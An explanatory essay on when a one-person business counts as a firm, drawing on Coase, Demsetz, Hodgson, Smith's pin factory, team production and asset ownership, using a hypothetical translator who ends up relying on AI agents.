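# When a one-person business becomes a firm, and whether a business with no human workers can be one

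## Four tests for calling a business a firm

In economics, a firm is a unit that produces goods or services for sale, but economists agree on little beyond that. Some say a firm begins when one person works under another's direction, and others say it begins when somebody owns the assets of a business. Organisation theorists look for a division of labour, and lawyers look for a legal entity. The choice of definition hardly matters for a car maker, which qualifies under all of them, but it matters a good deal for a business that one person runs alone or one in which software does the work that employees used to do.

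A hypothetical translator turns German contracts into English. She begins as a sole operator, with no employees or partners. She owns a laptop and a translation memory, a database of every sentence she has translated, which lets her reuse old work. After a few years she registers a company, which the law treats as a person separate from its owners. She holds all the shares and works exactly as before. Then the company hires an assistant, who writes first drafts while the translator revises them and deals with clients. Later the assistant leaves, and the translator brings in AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools. They draft the texts, check the terminology and send the invoices. The clients receive much the same English throughout. At which stage, if any, did the business become a firm?

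### Divided and coordinated work

Organisation theorists require more than one person. Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, defined an organisation in 1938 as a system of consciously coordinated activities of two or more persons. *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?* (Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig, 2014) starts from James March and Herbert Simon's definition. They described organisations as "systems of coordinated action among individuals and groups" who differ in their preferences, information, interests or knowledge. People who want or know different things don't automatically coordinate their work, so somebody or something has to do it.

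Puranam and colleagues draw four conditions from this and similar definitions. An organisation has more than one agent, boundaries that distinguish members from outsiders, a goal that belongs to the whole system, and members whose efforts can be expected to contribute to that goal. Two people can meet all four conditions, but an individual or a crowd without a purpose cannot.

Any such system has to solve four problems. Two make up the division of labour, which consists of breaking the goal into tasks and allocating the tasks to agents. The other two concern what the paper calls the integration of effort, which consists of giving the agents a reason to do their tasks and the information they need to fit those tasks together. On this account, an organisation exists exactly when all four problems have some solution, good or bad. The translator faces all four when she makes her first hire. She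 splits each job into drafting and revising, gives the drafting to the assistant, pays a salary, and supplies a glossary so that both of them use the same English word for the same German term. Before the hire she also drafted and revised, but she had nobody to hand the draft to and no need to pass on what she knew, and registering the company did not change that.

Wikipedia also passes the test, so anyone using the test to identify firms has to add that the organisation must sell what it makes. It is less clear how the test applies to software. Barnard's wording requires persons. Puranam and colleagues write of agents, but they use the word interchangeably with "individual" and assume that agents want compensation for their efforts. An AI agent that drafts contracts certainly needs the glossary, but it is much less obvious whether it needs a reward.

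### Authority over employees

The British economist Ronald Coase saw an employer's direction of workers as the mark of a firm. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) observed that a workman moves from one department to another because somebody orders him to, not because relative prices have changed. The worker has agreed by contract to obey an employer's directions within certain limits, for some payment, and the contract states only those limits. Coase thought firms exist because this arrangement can save the cost of bargaining on the market over every task.

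Coase used the law of master and servant to check his definition against real businesses. A servant owes personal service, and the master has the right to say when to work, what to do and how to do it. An independent contractor owes a result and decides how to reach it. The translator may tell her assistant at noon to stop translating a lease and start on a court judgment. If she buys drafts from a freelancer, she can insist on the agreed draft by Friday, but she cannot tell the freelancer what to work on in the meantime. Coase conceded in a note that there is no sharp line between the two cases, because the amount of direction varies.

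It follows that a sole operator is not a firm. Harold Demsetz, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew this inference in a conference talk, which the economist Peter Klein summarised in a blog post, *What Is a Firm?* (2012). The inference seems fair because Coase's legal test requires a second person who has agreed to take orders, although he also speaks broadly of the direction of "resources", and a translator directs her own laptop.

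Some economists deny that employers have any special authority. Alchian and Demsetz, in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), argued that an employer can only stop dealing with a disobedient employee, just as a customer can stop dealing with a grocer. The economist John Roberts replied that a tradesman who loses a customer keeps his shop and tools, while an employee who leaves a firm loses access to its equipment. The translator's assistant, for example, would lose access to the translation memory. But this reply depends on who owns the translation memory, and ownership is a separate test.

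### Ownership of assets

In Foss and Klein's (2011) reading, in *Entrepreneurship and the Economic Theory of the Firm*, the American economist Frank Knight, writing in 1921, defined the firm by the ownership of assets, not the employment of people. In a later essay for the Mises Institute, *What is a Firm, Anyway?*, Klein defines a firm as an entrepreneur plus the alienable assets that she owns and controls, with or without employees. Alienable assets are those she could sell to someone else, such as the laptop and the translation memory, but not her knowledge of German. Klein places Oliver Hart, known for his work on incomplete contracts, in the same tradition.

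Ownership gives the owner residual control, the right to decide how to use an asset when no contract or law has settled the question. For example, if a client's contract does not specify whether sentences from its lease may be reused in another client's lease, whoever owns the translation memory decides. Foss and Klein argue that ownership in this sense would be unnecessary if contracts could settle every such question in advance.

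By this test the translator is a firm from the day she owns her tools. If she registers a company and transfers the laptop and the database to it, the company owns them and she owns the company. Hiring the assistant makes no difference. A test that one person passes so easily cannot explain why some owners hire staff and others do not, and Foss and Klein accept that Knight's account needs Coase's contracting costs to explain this. The economist Bengt Holmström criticized the models of Hart and his colleague John Moore more harshly, in a remark that Hodgson (2002) quotes in *The Legal Nature of the Firm and the Myth of the Firm-Market Hybrid*: "there are really no firms in these models, just representative entrepreneurs." That is a serious fault in a theory of large companies, but a translator working alone can fairly be described as an entrepreneur with some assets.

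### Legal personality

Geoffrey Hodgson, a British economist, thinks his profession went wrong when it stopped treating the firm as a legal entity. A legal entity, or legal person, is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The translator's business becomes a legal person on the day she registers it as a company. From then on, her clients' contracts are with the company, and an unpaid invoice is a debt to the company, not to her.

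But Hodgson's own definition is stricter than registration. He defines a firm as an integrated and durable organisation of two or more people that acts openly or tacitly as a legal person, can own assets, and exists to produce goods or services for customers. It need not have employees, so a partnership without staff and a workers' cooperative both qualify. To count as an organisation, it must have criteria for telling members from non-members, a principle that settles who is in charge, and a chain of command. The translator's one-woman company is therefore a legal person but not a firm. If she had taken on the assistant without registering anything, Hodgson would probably have counted the two of them as a firm, since he is willing to include "a single person employing others". He requires a second person because of how he defines an organisation, whereas company law in many countries requires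 only one shareholder.

| Test | Self-employed | Registered company | With an assistant | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided and coordinated work | No | No | Yes | Open: are the agents members or tools? |
| Authority over employees | No | No, as she directs only herself | Yes | Open: can software take orders in Coase's sense? |
| Ownership of assets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open: what does the business own, and what does it rent? |
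| Separate legal personality | No | Yes, but one person is too few for Hodgson | Yes | Open: the company remains, but the second person has gone |

### Demsetz's dissent

On Demsetz's own view, the translator was already a firm when she took her first paid commission. Demsetz (2009), in *R. H. Coase and the Neoclassical Model of the Economic System*, defined the firm by its function of producing goods and services mainly for people who take no part in producing them. An independent contractor does that. Demsetz (1995), in *Agency and nonagency explanations of the firm's organization*, had already concluded, "A single person can constitute a firm." Such an "owner-worker" faces some of the same questions as large companies, such as how much to make herself rather than buy and how to monitor suppliers.

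Demsetz (1995) argued in *The firm of theory* that why firms exist and how they work inside are separate questions, and he thought Coase had conflated them. Explaining why firms exist requires saying what the alternative to a firm would be. For Coase it is the market, where a law office can buy translations instead of employing a translator. Demsetz instead compares the firm with a household that makes what it uses, and concludes that firms exist because specialisation is productive. On his account, someone who works through a German lease with a dictionary to rent a flat in Berlin is producing for herself, while a translator who does the same for a stranger is a firm.

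The same event can have opposite effects on firms under the two definitions. Suppose a website makes it much easier to find and pay a translator. Firms in Coase's sense shrink, because law offices that used to employ translators now buy from outside. Firms in Demsetz's sense become more important, because more people can make a living translating for strangers and fewer have to translate for themselves. Both statements can be true because "firm" means something different in each. Demsetz thought Coase's definition was better suited to studying internal organisation and did not want economists to give it up. He found his own definition implicit in the older theory of prices and used it to show how prices coordinate specialised producers.

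In the blog post *Harold Demsetz 1930 2019* (2019), the economist Paul Walker objects that Demsetz's definition leaves out how production is organized. If independent people arrange it all by contract with one another, Demsetz has defined production through the market rather than a firm. Foss and Klein mention a related argument that if contracting cost nothing, even one-person firms would disappear, because consumers could deal directly with the owner of each input. That argument has little force when contracting is costly. A client who needs a lease in English by Friday does not want to bargain separately for an hour of German, a laptop and a database. Walker's objection is harder to answer, because Demsetz's definition treats a translator working alone and an agency with two hundred staff alike. Under that definition, switching from the assistant to AI agents also makes no difference,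 provided that strangers still pay for the translations.

### Choosing a definition

After Demsetz's talk, Klein wondered whether to ban the word "firm" from scientific discussion. More seriously, he concluded that the right definition depends on the problem, a point he repeats in the Mises Institute essay. He suggests asking which important research questions a definition helps to answer.

The economist Fritz Machlup took a similar position in 1967, after listing ten concepts of the firm. Hodgson rejected it, arguing that definitions may serve different purposes but may also refer to different things. A legal entity and a factory, for example, are separate objects, so each needs its own name.

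In practice the two positions are fairly close. The authority test determines whether the assistant can claim an employee's holiday pay, and the legal test determines whether the translator's flat is at risk from creditors. If the assistant sets up in competition, the ownership test determines who keeps the translation memory. If a client finds one German term translated two ways in the same contract, coordination has failed. People in each of these situations can still say "firm" as long as they make clear which test they mean.

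### Owner, manager and worker

The AI column of the table is hard to fill in partly because "a business without humans" can mean several things. An owner holds residual control over the assets, a manager directs the daily work, and a worker carries it out. A sole operator fills all three roles, so the distinction is hard to see in her case, but different people can easily fill them. Coase noted that one entrepreneur may sell his services to another for a fixed sum. Ludwig Lachmann, an economist whom Klein quotes in the Mises Institute essay, described the owner's decisions as of a "higher order" than the manager's, which presuppose them.

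When AI agents replace the assistant, the business loses one human worker. The translator still owns and manages it, and as long as she revises the drafts, she works in it too. If she stops revising and only picks the clients and the deadlines, the business has no human workers, but it still has a human owner and manager. If she leaves clients and prices to the agents as well, AI runs the business and she only owns it. An AI-run business can also have human workers: agents could take the orders and set the fees while people do the translating. Whether a business can do without a human owner depends on who or what the law allows to own a company.

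These changes affect some tests more than others. Authority in Coase's sense is a manager's power to direct a worker who has agreed to obey, so it is in doubt as soon as the last human worker leaves. Residual control belongs to the owner, so the translator keeps it even if she never opens another German contract.

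## The pin-maker and the pin factory: what dividing work gains, and why it need not create a firm

The case for treating divided work as the start of a firm begins with Adam Smith's description of a small pin workshop in *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it and a fourth pointed it. There were about eighteen operations in all, ending with whitening the pins and putting them into paper. The workshop had ten men, so some did two or three of these jobs. Together they could make about twelve pounds of pins in a day. At more than 4,000 pins to the pound, that comes to at least 48,000 pins, or 4,800 per man. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not make twenty pins in a day, and perhaps not even one. Dividing the work therefore seemed to multiply each man's output by at least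 240.

Even gains this large don't show that a firm begins when people divide a job between them, unless people have to join a firm to get those gains.

### Skill, time and machines

Smith gave three reasons why dividing work raises output: each worker becomes more skilful, nobody loses time switching between tasks, and workers who concentrate on a single task tend to invent machines for it. He had human workers in mind, and identical copies of an AI agent may gain less.

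Adam Smith's evidence on skill comes from nail-making. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, and one who made them as a sideline could manage eight hundred to a thousand. Smith had seen boys who had never followed any other trade make more than 2,300. Yet each boy made the whole nail, blowing the bellows, heating the iron and forging every part. The boys had specialised in a product, which a sole operator can do too. For example, a translator who translates only contracts gets faster at them without hiring anybody.

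Smith argued that workers lose time when they switch tasks. His example was a country weaver who walks between his loom and his field and "saunters a little" whenever he takes up a new job. Peaucelle (2012), in *Rhetoric and Logic in Smith's Description of the Division of Labor*, objects that weavers wove in winter and farmed in summer, so they did not go back and forth like that. A lone pin-maker could similarly save time by drawing wire all Monday and pointing it on Tuesday.

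For machines, the example is a boy who opened and shut a valve on an early steam engine. He tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine, so that the engine worked the valve while he played. According to an editor's note to the chapter, the story is largely mythical. The later history of pins does not fit the argument very well either. In 1824 the American engineer Lemuel Wright patented a pin-making machine. After another manufacturer improved it, the machine combined eight operations under one worker's supervision. Peaucelle observes that output per worker rose even though labour was less divided.

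The factor of 240 is the weakest part of the case. Smith's lone man has no training, so the comparison changes both the worker's training and the division of work, and according to Peaucelle only apprentices made pins in that way. Peaucelle also doubts that Smith ever saw a pin workshop and thinks he took his numbers from French reference works, although 4,800 pins a day is roughly right for Normandy. Peaucelle reports that eighteenth-century workshops with three workers and those with twenty paid the same wages and had the same output per worker. That is evidence against a large gain from dividing the work more finely, but it doesn't show how one trained pin-maker would have compared with three.

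Dividing the work could make pins cheaper even if nobody worked faster. The mathematician Charles Babbage, whom Peaucelle quotes, noticed that wages in the trade ran from 4½ pence to 6 shillings a day, sixteen times as much. Someone who makes whole pins needs the skill of the best-paid worker and will want something like that wage all day, even for the easy jobs. An employer who divides the work pays the high wage only for the hours that need that skill.

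### Pins from separate workshops

None of these gains requires an employer. Smith wrote that most of the operations in pin-making were "likewise peculiar trades", meaning separate occupations. He used "division of labour" both for jobs inside a workshop and for trades that sell to one another. His chapter ends with the example of a labourer's woollen coat, the joint work of shepherds, sorters, combers, dyers, spinners, weavers and many others, some of whom live in distant parts of the country.

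Suppose each of the eighteen pin-making operations belongs to an independent craftsman with his own workshop. One draws wire and sells it to a neighbour, who straightens it and sells it to someone who cuts it, and so on until the last craftsman sells papers of pins to a shopkeeper. The craftsmen divide the work as finely as a factory would. Nobody takes orders from anybody else, so there is no firm by the authority test, but there are eighteen by the ownership test because each man owns his tools.

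Gun-making in Birmingham came close to this. The economist George Stigler used it as an example in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951), which restated one of Smith's theorems. In 1861 the trade employed 5,800 people in the borough, most of them in a small district around St Mary's Church. The master gun-maker seldom had a factory. He bought barrels, locks, sights and triggers from independent makers, stored them in a warehouse and gave them to a long succession of craftsmen who each did one step. "Jiggers" worked on the breech end of the barrel, "stickers" let the barrel and lock into the stock, and others hardened, polished or engraved. Stigler recommended this history to anyone who believes that dealings between firms are expensive and those inside firms are free. He added in a note that Birmingham seems to have been poor at technical experiment, since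 the methods that later transformed the trade came from America.

Coase had made the general argument in 1937, against the British economist Maurice Dobb. Dobb, expanding on a view he took from the historian Abbott Usher, held that as work becomes more divided, firms have to integrate it or it "would collapse into chaos". Coase replied that prices obviously do this already. If too few people straighten wire, the price of straightened wire rises and more people take up straightening, without anyone having planned it. Coase thought the question still to be explained was why an employer should ever take the place of prices.

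Dobb's objection to treating divided work as enough to show that a firm exists seems to me unanswerable in the form he gave it, because work in Birmingham was divided among people who had no common employer.

### The cost of using prices

Coase's own explanation was the cost of bargaining on the market, which economists now call a transaction cost. It includes the cost of finding out the going prices. With eighteen workshops, a batch of pins involves seventeen sales of half-finished goods, and each time the buyer and seller have to agree on a price, inspect the goods and settle the bill. A factory owner instead makes one lasting contract with each worker, and the man who draws the wire needs no contract with the man who straightens it. Usher had noticed that buying and selling half-finished goods wasted energy, but Coase complained that Usher had not asked why people kept doing it.

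A pin merchant who wants a year's work from a pointer does not know in January which sizes he will need in June. Because the choice of sizes matters to him and may not matter to the pointer, their contract sets only limits and lets the merchant direct the details. Coase thought this uncertainty mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually state his main requirements in advance.

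Coase gave several reasons why a single enormous firm does not make everything, even though direction saves so much trouble. As an owner organises more transactions, each further one may cost him more to organise, and he more often puts people and materials to the wrong use. He may also have to pay more for them, because some people prefer a small business. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

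Suppose a pin manufacturer spends 20 pence a week on haggling with each outside workshop and checking its goods. If he hired his own workers, the time he spent supervising them would cost him 5 pence for the pointing, 12 for the heading and 30 for the whitening, which has to be done across town. He takes over the pointing and the heading, because supervising them costs less than dealing with the workshops, and goes on buying the whitening. A cheaper way of sending messages could move the boundary between what he makes and what he buys in either direction, since it makes both supervising and buying easier. Coase made the same point about the telephone. A sales tax would encourage larger firms, because it falls on sales between workshops but not on the same handovers inside a factory, although Coase doubted that taxes had brought firms into existence.

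Coase took a historical example from one of Dobb's own books. When bonded labour ended in Russian industry, the factory lost its purpose, and regained it only when power machinery arrived after 1846. In Coase's reading, directing workers became worthwhile again once machines had brought them together in one place. But workers can use a shared machine without having the same employer. Coase mentions that a weaver in the Lancashire cotton industry could rent power and shop-room, and get looms and yarn on credit.

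### Tasks too small for a specialist

Division of labour plays only a small part in this account, and later economists tried to give it a larger one. Stigler asked which jobs a firm does for itself. He pictured a firm as a series of functions, such as storing materials, processing them, selling the product and giving credit to buyers, each with its own costs. Some functions cost less per unit when done in larger volumes, so a specialist serving the whole industry could do them more cheaply than each firm could alone. But a small industry has too little of this work to keep a specialist in business, so each firm does it itself.

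As the industry grows, specialists take over the function that firms used to perform themselves. Each pin-maker in a town that makes few pins would put his own into paper, but if the town made millions, somebody could make a living just by papering pins, as people already did in Smith's day. The first specialist has a monopoly, but he cannot charge his customers more than it would cost them to do the job themselves. When the industry declines, the surviving firms have to take the function back.

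Stigler found this pattern in cotton machinery. At first each mill had a shop that built and repaired its own machines. Machine-building then became a separate industry, whose firms gradually gave up sidelines such as building locomotives and designing mills. When demand for cotton machinery fell in the 1920s, they added new products, including oil burners and refrigerators. Stigler's broader figures are weaker evidence. The share of listed manufacturing companies with plants that supplied one another in sequence fell from 13 per cent of 4,635 companies in 1919 to 10 per cent of a longer list in 1937, but he admitted that the companies which still did this might have accounted for a larger share of output. Garicano (2009) found that the share of lawyers working in firms that specialise in one field rises with the size of the market, as we would expect if Stigler is right.

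This restores the division of labour as an explanation of what firms do, but it does little to show when a one-person business becomes a firm, because more division of labour can make it easier to remain a sole operator. When the market grows, people divide the work more finely and each firm does less of it. A translator in a small town may have to keep her own accounts and find her own clients, while one in a large city can pay others to do both.

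### Tasks that nobody buys yet

In *The Division of Labor and the Firm*, the economist Per Bylund (2011) makes the bolder claim that a firm is a place where people divide work more finely than the surrounding market can support. Mises Daily's *The Firm and the Division of Labor* gives the example of a bakery. Someone who is very quick at forming loaves cannot make a business of that alone, because bakers do not sell unformed dough or buy unbaked loaves. An entrepreneur can solve this by hiring several bakers at once and giving each of them one step, so that the steps each baker depends on are being done from the first day.

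Bylund expects the entrepreneur to pay these bakers more than they could earn elsewhere, because they must learn a skill that nobody else buys. If the bakery does well, others copy it. In time, enough people form loaves for a living that a baker can buy the service on the market, and the original firm can stop doing some of its work in-house.

This answers Coase, because prices can coordinate people who sell half-finished pins to one another but not a task that has never had a price. It also gives the employer something to do beyond what Bylund says the firm does in Coase's theory, which is copy what the market would have done anyway.

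I am less sure that Bylund's theory works as a general account of firms. Most pin-making operations were already separate trades in Smith's time, so on this theory a pin workshop of 1776 had little reason to be a firm. The same goes for an ordinary bakery whose owner employs two people to bake whole loaves. A further question is why the entrepreneur has to hire specialist bakers when she could sign a supply contract with each of them on the same day. Bylund says that such narrow specialists need lasting contracts and, in practice, a single firm, partly because each could exploit the others' dependence. That may well be true, but it is an argument about the cost and risk of contracting, which is fairly close to Coase's. Bylund also cannot appeal to the employer's authority because, like Alchian and Demsetz, he denies that employers have any.

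### How large a team pays

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first appeared in 1992), the University of Chicago economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy model both the gain from dividing work and the cost of coordinating it. Their model assumes a product that requires a very large number of tasks. Every task is indispensable, so the task with the lowest output sets the output of the whole. A team of *n* equally able people shares the tasks equally. In a larger team, each person has fewer tasks and can spend more time learning each one, so output per person rises with *n*.

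Coordination costs rise with *n* as well. In a larger team, each member keeps a smaller share of what their effort produces, and so is more tempted to shirk. Anyone with an indispensable task can hold up the others and demand more. Miscommunication is also more common. Becker and Murphy subtract these costs from the gain. The best team size is reached when one more member would add as much to the costs as to the gain.

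An example with arbitrary numbers shows how this can make working alone the best choice. Suppose that each member of a team of *n* pin-makers produces 10√*n*, measured in hundreds of pins a day, and that coordination costs each member an amount *c* for every person in the team. Net output per person is then

*y* = 10√*n* − *cn*

As *n* grows, the gain rises at the rate 5/√*n* and the cost at the rate *c*. These rates are equal when √*n* = 5/*c*, so the best team size is *n* = (5/*c*)².

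| Coordination cost *c* | Best team size | Output per person before coordination | Coordination cost per person | Net output per person | Net output when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When coordination is easy, at *c* = 1, members of a team of 25 end up with almost three times as much as people working alone. At *c* = 2.5, members of a team of four end up with only a third more, and at *c* = 5 the best team is one person. Because team size must be a whole number, working alone is already best once *c* is higher than 10(√2 − 1), or about 4.1, which is how much a second person raises output per head before coordination is subtracted. These figures subtract *c* from a lone worker's output too, although she has nobody to coordinate with. Subtracting *c*(*n* − 1) per person instead would raise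 everybody's net output by *c* and leave the best team size the same.

The threshold also depends on how much people gain by specialising. If the 10 in the formula becomes 20, the best size becomes (10/*c*)², and at *c* = 5 a team of four does better than someone working alone. Becker and Murphy think that growing knowledge has increased the gain from specialising. Probably no more than 15 per cent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, but by the time Becker and Murphy wrote, more than 75 per cent of American physicians were.

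In Becker and Murphy's model, the size of the market limits the division of labour, as Smith held, only if the best team would include everybody in the market. They ask why England's several pin factories did not combine and divide the work further, given how cheap pins were to ship. One answer is that coordinating the larger factory would have cost more than the extra division of labour gained, although they allow that the factories may have made pins of different quality or served local markets. They object similarly to Stigler. A pin-maker could put pins into paper for the whole town while still competing with the others in making them, so a shortage of papering work does not by itself explain why every firm papers its own pins.

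One team in Henry Ford's trials of the assembly line may have been too large. According to Peaucelle, assembling a car took 2.85 hours of labour on a single line of 177 workers, but 1.55 hours on three parallel lines with 78 workers each. He treats the machinery as constant, but Ford was changing the organisation in other ways during these trials, so I would not attribute all of the difference to team size.

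### Teams that are not firms

Here *n* is the size of what Becker and Murphy call a "team", the people who cooperate on a product, whether they work for one firm or trade across several. It is not the number of people a firm should employ. A company that supplies car doors to General Motors belongs to the team that makes the car. The 25 pin-makers in the example could work in one factory or run 25 workshops, and the formula would give the same answer for both if coordination cost the same. Which arrangement they choose depends on whether a firm's rules or contracts between firms coordinate them more cheaply, which is Coase's problem.

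The formula also defines working alone more strictly than most sole operators would. A team of one does every task itself, like a baker who grows his own wheat and builds his own oven. The translator is the only person in her business, but she belongs to a large team, because other people made her laptop and a law office uses her English text to finish a job of its own. Labour is therefore already divided before she hires anyone. When she takes on her first employee, some of that divided work starts to take place inside the business.

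An organisation needs divided work, but the Birmingham gun quarter had plenty of it and was not a single organisation, let alone a firm. If a master gun-maker had bought out the lock-makers and jiggers, put them all on wages and registered the business, it would have been a firm by all four tests. Every worker could still have gone on doing the same job.

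## Two workers loading a truck: why joint work calls for a boss or an owner

A Birmingham gun-maker could pay a lock-maker by the lock, because he could count the locks. But in some work, each person's output can't be counted. In their 1972 article, Alchian and Demsetz described two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck together. The loaded truck does not show how much each man lifted. Alchian and Demsetz thought this difficulty explains why firms exist.

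### Slacking on a shared job

Suppose two workers lift a crate that is too heavy for one. If either lets go, it stays on the ground, so each can fairly claim credit for the whole lift. Together they would be claiming credit for two crates when they loaded only one. Alchian and Demsetz called this team production. The team produces more than its members would produce separately, so nobody can work out each member's contribution from the total. Someone could watch the workers instead, but watching takes time and is hard to do while lifting a crate.

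Suppose a day's loading is worth 100 when both men work hard, 50 when one of them slacks and 20 when both do. They share the money equally. A man who works hard all day bears the sweat and sore muscles alone, and to him they are as bad as losing 30.

| | Value of the loading | First man's share, less effort | Second man's share, less effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work hard | 100 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
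| Only the second works hard | 50 | 25 | 25 − 30 = −5 |
| Both slack | 20 | 10 | 10 |

If the second man works hard, the first gets 20 by working and 25 by slacking. If the second man slacks, the first loses 5 by working and gains 10 by slacking. The first man therefore does better by slacking in either case, and so does his partner. Both slack and get 10 each, when they could have had 20 each by working. When his partner is working, a man's effort adds 50 to the total and costs him 30, so it is worthwhile, but he gets only 25 of the 50. A man who loads small boxes alone doesn't have this problem, because he keeps everything his effort brings in.

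Alchian and Demsetz's solution is a third person who specialises in watching the men, pays each a fixed wage and dismisses him if he slacks. Left to themselves, the men end up with 10 each, so she has to pay each of them at least 40 to make a day of hard work worthwhile. The two wages total 80, leaving 20. All three can gain if her time costs less than 20, but if it costs more, the men are better off putting up with the slacking.

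The monitor can slack too, so Alchian and Demsetz let her keep whatever is left after she pays the wages. If she stops watching and one man stops trying, the loading brings in 50, she still owes 80, and she loses 30. Hart (1989), in *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, lists the other rights Alchian and Demsetz gave her. She may observe the work, she is the only party who has a contract with everyone else, she may change who belongs to the team, and she may sell her position. Because each loader's contract is with her, she can replace one without renegotiating with the other. The right to sell lets her profit from improvements that pay off after she leaves. In this theory, whoever holds these rights owns the firm.

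Hart doubts that the monitor has to run a firm, since independent contractors already audit one another. The two loaders could stay self-employed and pay an outside inspector to report on both of them. The inspector has less reason to watch carefully than a monitor who keeps the profit, but he may have a reputation to protect.

### The overseer with a whip

If supervision makes the loaders better off, they should be willing to pay for it themselves. *The Contractual Nature of the Firm* (Cheung, 1983) describes large groups of workers in China before communist rule who towed wooden boats from the riverbank and agreed to the hiring of a monitor who whipped them. In his Mises Institute essay, Klein infers from this example that workers may hire a boss as easily as a boss hires workers.

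There is hardly any evidence that this happened. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2022), in *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them?*, traced the story to Cheung's mother, who told it to Cheung when he was a seven-year-old wartime refugee in Guangxi. Cheung said in 2018 that she might have made it up to entertain him. Later writers moved the boat to the Yangtze and added a shocked female passenger, American in one version and English in another. The story still makes sense as a thought experiment, because people who know that they will all slack can gain by paying someone to stop them.

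Cheung also argued, in a passage that the blog post *Incentives matter* (2008) quotes, that even if every puller were perfectly honest, measuring each one's effort would cost too much. The pullers would have to choose some other measure, and agreeing on one would be so hard that they would need an agent to arbitrate. The monitor would therefore have a job even if nobody shirked, as long as the pullers cared how they divided the fee.

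### Selling the right to give orders

Alchian and Demsetz compare an employer to a grocer's customer, and the comparison also applies to the monitor, since the worst she can do to a disobedient loader is dismiss him. Hart considers their comparison a serious objection to Coase, but he mentions the economist Scott Masten's legal reply that employees owe their employer duties of loyalty and obedience that independent contractors do not.

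Herbert Simon had defended the employer's authority on different grounds in 1951. As Hart summarises the argument, it can be efficient for a worker to accept an employer's authority if the worker hardly minds which task he does but the employer cares a lot. An example is the pin merchant and the pointer who did not mind which sizes he made.

Wernerfelt (2024), in *The Adaptation Cost Theory of the Firm and the Resource-Based View*, builds on Simon's definition. An employee agrees to one price for any task within a certain set and follows orders without renegotiating each time the employer's needs change. This is attractive because bargaining is costly. The trucker and the loader could price every task in advance, bargain over each task when it comes up, or agree on a single wage for all of them. Wernerfelt assumes that settling one price for many tasks costs less than settling a separate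 price for each.

Suppose there are fifty possible tasks around the yard. Agreeing on the price of one task costs 1, so a full price list costs 50. Agreeing on a wage that covers all fifty costs 5. Bargaining afresh costs 1 every time the trucker's needs change. If the two of them discount the future by 1 per cent from one change to the next, the present value of this bargaining is 1/0.01 = 100, so the wage is cheapest. If the trucker needed only three different tasks, a price list would cost 3, less than the wage. If his needs changed so seldom that the discount rate between changes was 50 per cent, separate bargains would cost 1/0.5 = 2, less than either the wage or the price list.

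This partly answers Alchian and Demsetz. A grocer has a price list and a freelance loader quotes for each job, but an employee does neither, and this remains true even if dismissal is the only punishment available. Wernerfelt also explains why the parties keep to the arrangement. Only the loader knows when a task is unusually hard on him, and only the trucker knows how much the task is worth. The loader may plead hardship about as often as hardship really occurs, and the trucker may insist anyway about as often as he really has an urgent need. If either does so more often than that, they return to haggling over every task. The threat of haggling works only when the trucker's needs change often, because otherwise the haggling would be too far off to matter.

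The two theories therefore disagree about when a firm starts. Alchian and Demsetz require joint output that somebody must monitor, whereas for Wernerfelt a trucker becomes an employer when he puts one loader on a wage, even if the two never touch the same crate. Specialisation can favour buying a service on the market instead of hiring. An employee gets to know his boss's habits but keeps switching tasks, while someone who sells one service does it all day for different customers. A large firm can offer both advantages because it has enough work of one kind, such as plumbing, to employ a specialist full time.

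### Who owns the truck

Neither theory so far addresses who owns the truck. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls ten days in the summer of 1983 that he and Sanford Grossman spent on the difference between a firm and a contract. They first considered authority, but an ordinary supply contract may let the buyer choose the quantity, which is also a kind of authority. Because real contracts are incomplete, they turned to residual control, the owner's right to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

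Hart gives the example of a power plant next to a coal mine. Their contract covers many years, but nobody thought to limit the ash in the coal. Ten years later, ashy coal costs the plant more to burn and the mine less to produce. The mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive for the plant. Economists call this a hold-up. A plant owner who expects this may instead build halfway between several mines and pay more for transport every year.

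The plant's owner could prevent the hold-up by buying the mine. He could then order cleaner coal and replace a manager who refused. But the manager, who used to own the mine, would need his permission to try a better way of running it. He could demand part of the gain in return, so she would have less reason to look for improvements. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides always reach a sensible deal eventually, so the only damage is the investments people don't make because they expect to lose the benefit.

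In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), Baker and Hubbard looked for this trade-off in American trucking. A trucking company's dispatcher usually arranges the return load when the truck is already on the road, so the driver's contract cannot specify it. By convention, a driver who owns his truck may turn the load down and drive off. A company driver can quit, but then he has to find his own way home. But a company driver doesn't pay for wear on the engine, as an owner-driver does, so he may prefer to drive fast and take a longer break.

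Suppose a return load is worth 100 and costs the company 60 to find, while careful driving saves 40 in wear on the truck but takes away rest that the driver values at 20. If the driver owns the truck, he drives carefully, for a gain of 20. But he can refuse the load, so he can bargain for half its value. That leaves the company 50, less than the 60 it would spend on the search, so it doesn't search. If the company owns the truck, it can keep most of the load's value, say 90, so it searches, for a gain of 40, but the driver no longer takes care. The company should own this truck because the gain is larger. A logging truck usually comes back empty, so its driver should own it. If an onboard computer records how the truck is driven, the company can own the truck and also pay for careful driving, which raises the gain to 60.

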